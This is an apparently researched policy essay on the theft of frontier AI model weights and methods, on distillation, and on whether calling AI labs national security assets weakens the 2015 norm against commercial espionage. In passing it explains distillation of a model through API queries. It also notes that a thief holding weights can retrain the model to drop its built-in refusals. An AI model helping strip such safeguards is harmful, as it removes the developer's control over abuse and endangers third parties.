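# Treating Frontier AI as a National Security Asset and Keeping the Norm Against Commercial Espionage

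## Frontier models, their theft, and two ways to describe it

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies and institutes that develop these models. They sell access to their models for office work, programming and research, but the same models can also be useful to armies and intelligence agencies. Governments therefore have both economic and security reasons to care when someone steals one.

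States have long spied for national security, even as they punish the foreign spies they catch. On paper, they treat spying on foreign firms to help their own firms differently. In 2015 the United States, China and the G20 group of large economies each stated that states should not conduct or support cyber theft of business secrets for competitive advantage. A frontier AI lab is a private business with many such secrets, but many officials in Washington also believe the country's security depends on it. The White House has directed national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI from foreign threats, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The more firmly a government describes its labs as national security assets, the easier it may become for a rival to argue that stealing from them is ordinary spying.

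### What a thief can take

Most of a finished model is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. During training, a developer runs text and other data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and uses an algorithm to adjust each weight so that the next predictions are slightly better. After enough rounds, the weights hold the model's abilities. A much smaller component, the architecture, specifies how the weights combine to turn an input into an answer.

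RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to keep model weights safe. It focused on weights because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Its figures come from an earlier generation of models. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million and took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year). Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Anyone who wants to reproduce such weights from scratch has to pay for the computing again, and also needs the data and the training techniques. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).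 At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Copying the file leaves the lab with a working original, but the lab loses control over how the model is used. When customers use a model over the internet, it runs on the lab's computers, and the lab can watch for abuse, refuse requests or close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to drop whatever refusals the lab built in. A court may order a thief to delete the file, but even if the thief complies, nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. By RAND's count, at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, put a model that was then among the most capable in the world permanently beyond its developer's control.

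Methods are easier to steal than weights but harder to use. An engineer can memorize an architecture, as RAND points out, and many people in a lab have to know it. Few of them need to read the full weights, which run to terabytes and which a lab can put behind interfaces that resist copying. But someone who steals methods must still find data and chips and pay for the training. Stolen methods also stay useful longer than stolen weights. The weights fall behind as the lab trains its next model, whereas the thief can use a better way of connecting chips for every model they build from then on. Whether a foreign intelligence service would rather have methods or weights probably depends on how many chips its country can get.

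Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it does not require a break-in. The developer of the weaker model, the student, sends a large number of prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Further training then adjusts the student's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the teacher's answers, until it tends to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large one's skill. The copy is partial because what the student learns depends on which prompts its developer chose, and the teacher's weights never leave the lab. A lab that notices an outsider doing this can close the accounts, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given. Three US security agencies have accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale,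 according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### What is publicly known

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its finding is only limited reassurance, because an intelligence service that had copied a model would try to keep the theft secret, and the lab might never notice. A lab that did notice would have to consider its customers and investors before telling anyone.

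The closest case since then appears to be a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and customises models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals got in twice in October 2026, the second time through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, listed model weights among the data affected. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a summary of the company's notice on the Chinese site DoNews, specified that the intruders reached unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. They were mainly after access tokens, digital keys that let a person run a model at somebody else's expense and that sell well on illicit markets. That outsiders reached model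 weights through a supplier's supplier ought to worry larger companies, but the weights did not come from a frontier lab, and the coverage describes a gang out for money, with no mention of a state behind it.

Former officials assume that states are interested in frontier models. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that if you were China's Ministry of State Security, "you're looking at frontier model companies". This is a judgement about where a sensible spy would look, and Defense One, which reported the hearing, mentions no stolen model.

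The best-documented theft from a leading American AI developer involved hardware and methods. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. While founding an AI company in China, he had taken more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

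Ding's overturned espionage convictions matter more here than the theft convictions that stood. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the ruling depended on a difference in US law, which requires a connection to a foreign state for economic espionage but not for trade secret theft. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing power. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's conclusion that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The case is therefore not a proven example of commercial espionage, which means spying by a state to give its own companies or industries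 an advantage. Ding stole for his own business, and the trial did not establish that any government had prompted him to do it.

The State Department nevertheless sanctioned Ding's business network while he was appealing his remaining convictions, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, put the number of sanctioned entities at five. The executive branch was now treating as foreign policy what a court had treated two months earlier as one man's theft from his employer.

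### One theft, two descriptions

Ding's case doesn't involve a foreign intelligence service, the actor that causes the real difficulty, so an invented case is more useful. Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a lab's network and copies the weights of its newest model over several weeks. By the time the lab notices, the service is using its copy to look for flaws in other countries' software, and a cloud company in the same country has begun to sell a product whose answers seem similar to those of the lab's model. The lab's government is confident that it knows who did it, and now has to say in public what was wrong with the theft.

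A government can describe the act as the theft of a company's property. A private firm spent a fortune on the model, and a foreign competitor now sells the result without having paid for it. This description brings the case under the 2015 commitment, which China also made, and any country with valuable companies can see its own interest in the complaint. Prosecutors can use ordinary trade secret law and need not prove a link to a foreign government. But the description also makes the loss look like a private one. Companies usually pay for their own security, and a government that speaks only of property has given no special reason for its intelligence agencies to protect this firm rather than a maker of engines or medicines. The thieves can also reply that they wanted the model for their country's defence, whereas the commitment concerns commercial advantage.

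The government can instead call the theft an attack on a national security asset, which gives its agencies a reason to act and its legislature a reason to fund them. The need for this support is real. The former officials who spoke to the House committee wanted more intelligence resources to protect AI companies, and Defense One notes that the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI comparable to its directives on quantum technology. A lab facing a well-funded foreign intelligence service could reasonably want all the help that the label brings.

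The drawback is that the foreign service can agree with this description. If the lab is a national security asset, the service's officers were collecting intelligence on a rival's national security, which is the job of intelligence services, including those of the United States. Cilluffo meant his remark about frontier model companies as a warning, but a Chinese diplomat could repeat it almost word for word as a defence. The victim could still expel diplomats, charge the hackers and improve its security, as states do when they uncover a spy in a ministry, but it would have more trouble persuading other countries that anyone had broken a rule.

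In practice, officials use both descriptions. When the Justice Department announced the Ding verdict, the US Attorney in San Francisco spoke of foreign interests seeking "an unfair competitive advantage while putting our national security at risk", and RAND likewise gives both commercial and national security reasons for protecting weights. The two descriptions are compatible because the same file can be a firm's most valuable product and something its government must keep from rivals. A government could also object, without mentioning the owner, that a stolen copy running without safeguards endangers third parties. Whether describing models as security assets weakens the complaint about stolen property depends on which test the 2015 commitment sets. The victim's description may change little if only the thief's purpose counts, but it may concede a good deal if the kind of organization robbed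 matters.

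## What the norm against commercial espionage forbids and allows

The 2015 commitment covers only some thefts from companies, so a government that wants to invoke it has to show that the theft it suffered is covered. Three tests can separate the covered thefts from the rest. A purpose test depends on whether the state took the secrets to help a company compete or to protect the country. A recipient test depends on whether the secrets end up with a manufacturer or a ministry. A target test depends on whom the spies robbed, and would allow theft from a defence ministry but not from a maker of solar panels.

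The tests often give the same result. If a state's hackers copy a car maker's designs and pass them to a domestic rival that wants to catch up, the theft fails all three. The results can differ when a navy steals plans from a private shipyard to learn how quiet an enemy's submarines are. The purpose and the recipient are military but the victim is a business, so the theft fails only a target test that protects businesses.

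### How the rule grew up in Washington

American intelligence agencies applied a version of the rule to themselves for decades before China or the G20 endorsed it. Rascoff (2016), in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, traces it to the Nixon administration, when Japanese car makers were beginning to threaten American ones. The president's intelligence advisory board considered whether spies should help American manufacturers. Its members "discussed it ad nauseam", their chairman later recalled, and concluded that the government should not share commercial secrets with firms, even if the firms lost business as a result.

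Admiral Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Jimmy Carter, disagreed. He asked what counted as a national security matter if the economy did not. His senior staff objected so strongly that he dropped the idea, though he still believed in it after he left office.

The question came back when the Soviet Union collapsed and the CIA had to justify its existence. One senator introduced a bill to abolish the agency. Dan Glickman, a congressman who later chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told a hearing in 1992 that the withering of American industry was probably a greater danger than the former Russian empire. But Robert Gates, the CIA's director, said the agency "does not, and will not, engage in commercial espionage". His successor, James Woolsey, took the same position in 1993 after a White House review, and a bipartisan commission agreed in 1996.

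None of these men promised not to spy on foreign companies. Woolsey acknowledged in 2000 that the United States stole secrets from them, and *Reflections on U.S. Economic Espionage, Post-Snowden* (Goldsmith 2013) lists the three main areas he named: how sanctions were working, who was paying bribes, and which private firms held technology with both civilian and military uses. The agencies also gave American businesses some help. Gates explained that if the CIA found a foreign service spying on an American company, it usually found a way to warn the company. In Rascoff's summary, the agencies could protect firms against losses but could not help them make gains.

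The rule became much more public after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked the agency's documents in 2013. The leaks and Snowden's interviews suggested that American intelligence agencies had spied on Swiss banks and on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. James Clapper, who oversaw the American agencies, replied that they did not steal trade secrets for American companies, or give those companies intelligence, "to enhance their international competitiveness or increase their bottom line".

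Goldsmith (2015), in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, examined what Clapper's sentence left open. Clapper had not denied that agencies stole foreign firms' trade secrets. Under his wording, they could do so for the government's own use, and could even pass the secrets to an American firm if the aim was something other than making the firm more competitive. A defence contractor, for instance, might need secret intelligence to design a weapon. Clapper's sentence therefore rules out such theft only when a company is the beneficiary and commercial success is the aim.

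In January 2014 Barack Obama gave the rule the force of a presidential order. Under Presidential Policy Directive 28, the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), agencies may collect "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" only to protect the national security of the United States or friendly countries. Giving American companies or business sectors "a competitive advantage" is not an authorized purpose. The rule depends only on the purpose of the collection, not on which foreign firm is targeted. An analyst who intercepted a foreign firm's bids to help an American firm would break it even if the agency never shared them.

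Under a footnote to the ban, identifying "trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction" does not count as seeking competitive advantage, so most of the spying Woolsey described is still allowed. If the NSA learns that a foreign company has bribed a minister, and an American company wins the contract once the bribe comes to light, the NSA has not broken the rule. The directive also applies only to signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications and other electronic signals. If the CIA recruits an engineer inside a foreign company, only the older, unwritten policy restrains it.

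### The words of 2015

The United States then tried to get other governments to accept the distinction. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American nuclear, metals and solar businesses, and by August 2015 the government was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from such thefts. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, he and Obama each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" any "cyber-enabled theft" of trade secrets, confidential business data or other intellectual property that was carried out with "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies" or whole industries (Burke 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). The pledge has no legal force, but Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a note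 for Congress, read it as China's first apparent acceptance that hacking for commercial gain differs from hacking for national security.

"Conduct or knowingly support" covers a government's own officers and the outsiders it pays or assists. Because of the word "knowingly", a government is not to blame for criminals it has never heard of. It is less clear whether a government breaks the pledge if it learns of a thief and does nothing. Xi had gone further in a speech in Seattle a few days before the pledge, promising that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form" or encourage anyone else to. The G20 (2015) communiqué, from that November's Antalya summit, has nearly the same wording as the pledge but omits "knowingly".

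The gap matters because states often work through contractors. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, with stealing business secrets from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail “Norm” Against Commercial Espionage* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2017) notes that Boyusec was ostensibly private, but that several outside investigations had connected it to China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors could charge the employees without establishing the firm's relationship with the ministry, but a diplomat who wanted to invoke the 2015 pledge would have to establish it.

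"Cyber-enabled" restricts the pledge to theft by computer. On a narrow reading, the pledge doesn't cover an employee who carries documents out of the office or the foreign officer who recruited him. This is a large omission if ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, is right that insiders remain the "most damaging vector" for Chinese theft of American technology. But on the same visit China also endorsed a broader principle, in a clause on technology and trade that doesn't mention computers. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), both countries affirmed that states should not conduct or knowingly support "misappropriation of intellectual property" for competitive advantage.

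The phrase about intent makes the pledge depend on a state's purpose. If a state steals a radar design for its air force and its electronics industry later benefits, the state has kept the pledge, at least if nobody planned that benefit. The pledge has no rule for mixed motives, and neither president explained whether a commercial aim must be the only aim, the main one, or just one of several for a theft to violate it. Burke thinks this omission may have seriously damaged the agreement, because so many new technologies have both civilian and military uses.

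The pledge bars theft meant to give companies an advantage. Read strictly, it does not require that a company receive the stolen files, so delivery is evidence of intent and not a separate condition. Neither the pledge nor the communiqué sets a test based on who the target is. They do not exempt stealing from firms that matter to a country's defence, nor do they shield a firm from security espionage because it is private.

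### Proving a purpose

A rule about purpose is hard to enforce because hackers who get into a company's network tend to copy whatever they can reach. Austin (2015), in *China's Cyberespionage*, argued that observing the hackers cannot reveal which files they came for. To prove a commercial purpose, American officials would need evidence such as a written order to collect for manufacturers, or signs that the hackers' unit had passed secrets to those companies. The 2014 indictment did allege that a Chinese state-owned firm had hired the unit to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. Yet Austin found that only one of the 31 counts charged theft of trade secrets for commercial benefit.

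Austin also observed that every manufacturer on the list of victims supplied the American armed forces. Westinghouse supplied naval reactors. SolarWorld, a maker of solar panels, had been selling to the Pentagon since at least 2009, and militaries use solar power for satellites and remote bases. He therefore argued that the companies would be legitimate targets of national security espionage.

That conclusion goes further than the 2015 wording. A spy can still steal from a defence supplier to help its commercial competitor, so a firm's military contracts do not make every theft from it a security theft, though they make a security motive more plausible. Under the texts, a theft is judged by its purpose, but outsiders often have to infer that purpose from the victim, so the target still matters as evidence.

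### The order of 2022

The current American rule is in Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). Joe Biden issued it after European courts struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. The order repeats both the ban on collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage and the exception for national security. It drops the 2014 footnote and does not define "competitive advantage".

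It adds a list of twelve legitimate objectives for signals intelligence. The list includes sanctions evasion and illicit finance, which restores part of the old footnote. Agencies may also study any entity that a foreign government controls, and any foreign organization that poses "a current or potential threat" to national security. A company can therefore fall within the list because of who controls it or how dangerous it seems. But both entries still require a security purpose, and the ban on spying for commercial advantage applies to every company. The president can add objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

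The order still appears to be in force. In July 2026, after the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of a supposedly independent trade regulator, privacy campaigners argued that the transatlantic data agreement built on the order could not survive. Insights Association's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is Still Working Despite SCOTUS Ruling* reported that the agreement remained in effect. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) said the European Commission was unlikely to repeal it, although a case before the EU's highest court could still invalidate it.

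The foundations are weaker than they were. Uren (2026), in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702*, notes that Donald Trump left the main privacy oversight board without a quorum when he dismissed three of its members in January 2025. The agreement also depends on what the legal site Lawfare calls "a revocable executive order". A president could drop the ban on commercial espionage without a vote in Congress, though American businesses might then lose their access to European data.

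### Four cases

Officials and their critics have argued about the rule mostly through a few examples, and the conclusions about these examples differ depending on the test used. In the table, the target test forbids spying on private companies but allows spying on governments.

| Act of espionage | Purpose test | Recipient test | Target test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on Airbus and giving the results to Boeing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
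| Spying on Petrobras to understand Brazil's policies | Passes if the aim is security | Passes if officials keep the results | Unclear, because the state controls the company |
| Spying on Huawei to learn whether its equipment is dangerous | Passes | Passes if officials keep the results | Fails if Huawei counts as private |
| Spying on foreign trade negotiators | Depends on how wide "security" is | Passes | Passes |

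Officials themselves cite the Airbus case as an example of what they would never do. Goldsmith (2014), in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle*, adds that, on Clapper's account, the NSA could still break into Airbus to analyse the French economy or prepare for trade talks. It might take exactly the same files in either case. The directive of 2014 looks stricter, because it permits the collection of private commercial information only for national security, but how much stricter it is depends on how national security is defined. The 2022 order uses the definition from an earlier order on classified information, which covers the country's foreign relations as well as its defence, so a lawyer could probably argue that it includes trade talks.

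Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said that spying on Petrobras, if proven, would be industrial espionage. The United States said in its defence that its agencies watch companies to trace terrorist money, enforce sanctions and foresee financial crises. The same intercepted emails could fit either description. Under the norm, analysts could use them to brief the American president on Brazil's energy policy, but not to tell an American oil company what Petrobras planned to bid for a field. People outside the agencies cannot check how the emails are used, so Clapper's assurance did little to calm those who already distrusted him.

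The security motive is easier to accept for spying on Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment. Its equipment carries other people's communications, and a foreign government would want to know whether Beijing could exploit it. If what the spies find persuades governments to stop buying from Huawei, its competitors will sell more, but under a purpose test their gain counts as a side effect. Rascoff adds that the norm seems compatible even with a policy of enriching particular firms, so long as officials believe that the firms' success makes the country safer. Under such a policy, commercial and security aims are hard to tell apart.

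American officials told the *New York Times* in 2014 that the NSA could spy on the other side in trade talks and pass what it learned to American negotiators, which also benefits the American industries and workers whose interests they defend. A negotiator who knows how far the other side will go on steel tariffs can win terms worth a great deal to every American steelmaker. Officials still regard this spying as acceptable, partly because a government's negotiating brief is not a company's trade secret. That reason is weaker for another reported target, Joaquín Almunia, then the European Union's antitrust commissioner, because antitrust officials hold confidential evidence from the companies they investigate.

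### Why the line runs where it does

Officials usually defend the norm on practical grounds. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 2000 that if the agency began helping companies, it would have to choose among them: "Corporate giants? The little guy? All of them?" Rascoff doubts that this explains much. Boeing has no significant American competitor in its main business, so the CIA could help it without favoring it over a domestic rival, yet officials name Boeing as the example of a company they cannot help.

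Goldsmith attributes the American position to national interest. The United States leads in most technologies and has the most powerful intelligence agencies. Its companies have little to gain from stolen foreign secrets and a lot to lose if other states steal theirs, while its government has much to gain from economic spying in general. The NSA estimated in the 1990s that its work had brought American industry tens of billions of dollars over several years. The American rule, which forbids stealing for a particular firm and permits nearly everything else, is ideal for a country in this position.

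Rascoff points out, however, that the United States kept the rule even when breaking it would have helped. American car makers could have used help against Japan in the 1970s, and the CIA needed a new mission in the early 1990s. He also asks why other rich countries did not adopt the same rule if it benefits countries with secrets to protect. Gates described the United States as "nearly alone in the world" in observing it, and named China and France among the countries that did not.

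Rascoff offers two explanations from inside the agencies. One is a fear of capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who deal with it. If spies worked to raise companies' profits, the companies would start to direct them, and the CIA could end up as a branch of the research departments at Boeing, Ford or IBM. The agencies kept companies at a distance by flatly refusing to do such work.

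The other is the culture of intelligence officers, who saw themselves as an elite serving the nation. Gates liked to quote one who was prepared to give his life for his country, "but not for a company". This would explain why Turner, an admiral from outside the CIA, wanted to abandon the rule, and why career officers stopped him. The evidence comes largely from CIA officials' accounts of themselves, and people tend to describe their own motives favorably. Rascoff himself does not think culture or fear of capture accounts for the whole record.

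These explanations hardly conflict, because they explain different events. Culture is a good explanation for why CIA officers refused commercial work in the 1970s, but it cannot explain why the State Department wanted China to refuse it too, whereas national interest can. Obama told reporters after the Antalya summit that the new norms had been "drafted by the United States", according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. If Rascoff is right about culture, there is also reason to worry about whether the United States will keep the rule itself. The NSA can collect company secrets in bulk without risking an agent's life, and he expects its lawyers to treat the rule as a text to interpret, with generous exceptions.

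### China's objection and the best reply

Chinese officials saw the same pattern of interests and thought it discredited the rule. They answered the 2014 indictments by accusing the United States of hypocrisy and double standards. In their view, as Goldsmith relays it from the *New York Times*, Washington had defined legal spying in a way that suited an economy built on private intellectual property and gave the NSA the widest possible freedom to eavesdrop on state-owned companies from China to Saudi Arabia.

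Goldsmith doubts that hypocrisy is the right word, since a country that follows its own self-serving rule is not a hypocrite. But he accepts most of the complaint. China's government is closely tied to its businesses, so a ban on sharing secrets with them requires a real change in how it works. The United States gives up little because its government lacks such close ties. Goldsmith adds that the United States was lax about other people's intellectual property when it was catching up. He had never seen an explanation of the American rule that would convince an audience abroad.

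Peter Swire, a member of the group that reviewed American surveillance for Obama after the Snowden leaks, made an economic argument for the norm that same week in IAPP's *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and Why Economic Espionage Is Different*. Companies spend money on research because they expect to profit from it before others can copy the results. Many inventions begin as trade secrets and are later patented, which makes them public and lets other inventors build on them. A state that steals the secret early reduces the expected profit from research, so companies do less of it. Ordinary companies also cannot afford to defend themselves against a foreign military, and whatever they spend on trying is a cost to the whole economy.

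Swire also argued from fair competition. SolarWorld had complained to the US government that Chinese competitors were selling panels below cost to drive it out of business. The hackers allegedly took its chief financial officer's cash flow projections. With those, the competitors would have known how long they had to keep their prices down.

This answer is better than Goldsmith allowed for, because it does not depend on the victim being American. The norm can suit the country that drafted it and still be good for others. The answer also explains the line between commercial and security espionage, since a stolen design undercuts the victim's prices when a competitor uses it but not when it stays in an intelligence archive. The point about the cost of defence fits the American position less well. A company cannot know whether the next intruder will want its secrets for an army or for a competitor,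 and has to pay for protection in either case. If that cost is a reason to forbid espionage, it also counts against the NSA's spying on Huawei and Petrobras.

Swire's argument will also persuade some governments less than others. A country whose companies have few secrets benefits immediately from stealing, and most of the research that its theft discourages would have happened elsewhere. The argument becomes more persuasive as a country produces more inventions of its own. Rascoff mentions China's growing technology industry as one possible reason Beijing was ready to accept the norm in 2015.

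China could accept the distinction without drawing it where the United States did. Less than three months before the Washington summit, China had adopted a National Security Law that explicitly includes economic security. Goldsmith and Williams conclude that, on this view, almost any economic goal of the Communist Party could count as a security goal. The United States has since moved in the same direction. Burke writes that during Trump's first term, American officials began to blur the line between economic and national security in their China policy, which gave Chinese officials another reason to regard stealing commercial technology as security work.

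## Whether the norm is still worth keeping

A government loses something by calling its AI labs national security assets only if the norm against commercial espionage still has some effect. Either the 2015 pledge must have reduced Chinese theft, or victims must still be able to use the pledge when China breaks it.

### The fall in Chinese hacking

Chinese break-ins at American companies fell steeply around the time of the pledge. The best-known figures come from the American cybersecurity company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The company suspected 72 groups that were based in China or served its interests. It counted more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic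 Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

The order of events makes it doubtful that the promise caused the fall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | FireEye counts more than 70 break-ins |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese officers with hacking |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi make the pledge |
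| December 2015 | Xi reorganises the army's hacking units |
| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than five break-ins |

FireEye concluded that the pledge was just one of many changes. Xi had been centralising control of the army's hackers and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, suspects the pledge and the crackdown were connected. In *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (Baker 2025), he guesses that generals had been selling stolen secrets to Chinese companies, and that Xi discovered the corruption when American complaints made him look into what the army was taking.

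Some of the fall in detected break-ins may also have come from hackers being harder to catch, rather than from less theft. Much of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the right measure was the damage to American economic interests, not the number of attacks.

Chinese hacking began to decline soon after the indictments of May 2014, before the pledge, so American pressure may have started the decline but the pledge probably did not. Pressure also produced the pledge. Segal and Laskai describe in *A New Old Threat* how Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official to negotiate when sanctions threatened to spoil Xi's visit. They add that in 2015 China reduced its hacking in the United States but increased it elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. An army reorganisation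 would probably have reduced hacking everywhere, so the shift looks more like a diplomatic decision. But FireEye recorded a combined decline across the United States and 25 other countries, which fits the reorganisation better. The pledge may have prolonged a decline already under way, but the public figures do not show by how much.

### The findings of breach

Three years after the pledge, American experts disagreed about whether China was keeping it. In July 2018, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, that "most people think it's holding". The same month, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) reported that Chinese hacking continued, but "at lower volumes" than before the pledge. Most of the operations detected against private industry targeted defence contractors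 with security clearances, or technology and communications firms whose products support government and private networks. Spies looking for military secrets would choose many of the same targets.

Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* warned against reading the document as evidence of growing theft, citing differences in definitions. Under the definition Congress gave the center, economic espionage includes any theft of a trade secret, whatever the motive. An American agency can therefore report extensive economic espionage without showing the commercial purpose that a breach of the pledge requires.

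In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still breaking into American firms in violation of the agreement, as Asia Times reported. Accusations of outright breach became more common later that year. In November the same office said the thefts had increased "in frequency and sophistication", according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that month that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike, which had seen Chinese attacks drop by more than 90% after the deal, said "they're back", according to The Washington Times (2018).

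The Trade Representative's findings call for some caution because they supported tariffs that the Trump administration wanted. But private security companies also reported that the espionage had resumed, and The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) reported that researchers in Australia, the United States and Germany had also found China breaking its commitments. The trade war may have contributed, as Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing saw little to gain from compliance once Washington had imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment. On that account, the pledge was a bargain that lasted while both sides benefited from it.

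In December 2018, Goldsmith and Williams called the strategy of charging Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure" in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. The hackers rarely faced trial, and the embarrassment and travel restrictions they suffered were tiny compared with the billions of dollars China gained. Several of the crimes in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise. Goldsmith and Williams concluded that the norm "simply does not exist", since massive theft continued with little penalty.

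Their evidence is uneven. One of their examples, the hack of the Marriott hotel chain, exposed passport numbers in bulk. Those are obviously useful to a spy agency that wants to track foreign officials, but not to a Chinese hotel company. The thefts from Siemens and Trimble in the Boyusec case are much closer to what the pledge forbids.

More recent figures look worse but are hard to interpret. Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, write that cyber theft of intellectual property quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. They work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and the US State Department paid for the project. In a shorter account of their work, The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025), the figure is for operations targeting private firms, and some of those operations may have had security aims. Better detection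 would also raise the number. Still, hardly anyone now argues that the pledge is holding. In testimony to a congressional commission in April 2026, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University recalled the early optimism but said he now heard "less optimism about any ideological restraint" (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn 2026).

### What theft costs the victims

A norm that prevented even a small share of thefts could be valuable if each theft does serious damage. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) tried to measure that damage. They collected 164 publicly known attempts at economic espionage against American firms, using court records, government announcements and news stories from 1995 to 2024. In 126 cases the thief delivered the secrets to somebody. They attributed 129 of the 164 attempts to China.

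They then ran an event study, which compared each victim with other firms in the same industry from four years before the theft to ten years after it. In their model, a firm's revenue in a given year depends on the firm's usual level, what happened to its whole industry that year, and how many years have passed since the theft began. Within five years, revenue and research spending at the victims had fallen by roughly 40% relative to the rest of the industry, and the losses lasted for up to a decade. Because these falls are relative, some victims may simply have failed to grow while their competitors did.

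Spies might choose firms that were about to decline anyway. To check this, Kao and Tadepalli looked at the 38 attempts that failed. In one, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded its secrets to take to a competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. If spies were choosing firms already headed for trouble, the targets of failed attempts should have declined too, but on average they did not. The difference between failed and successful thefts is statistically clear for revenue but not for research spending, where the data are noisier and spending falls by a large amount only after many years.

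This check is better than those in most similar studies, but it assumes that whether a theft succeeded had nothing to do with the firm's prospects. A well-run company may be better both at catching thieves and at growing, so the two groups would grow at different rates even if the thefts did no harm. The victims had not been falling behind before the thefts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

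A larger problem, which Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, is that the sample contains only thefts that were discovered and made public. These may have been unusually damaging, so the 40% figure should not be applied to the average theft. The revenue losses came entirely from cases in which the victims claimed above-median damages.

The results for whole industries are stranger. In the affected sectors, American exports fell by about 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports showed no net gain. If Chinese companies were using the stolen secrets to take customers from American ones, their exports should have risen. The comparison with failed attempts is also less reassuring here, because Chinese exports rose in sectors where the thieves had failed.

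The study supports part of Swire's argument that theft discourages research, since the victims spent less on research. But other firms in the same industries became about 5% more likely to file a patent, so there is little sign that theft discouraged whole industries from inventing.

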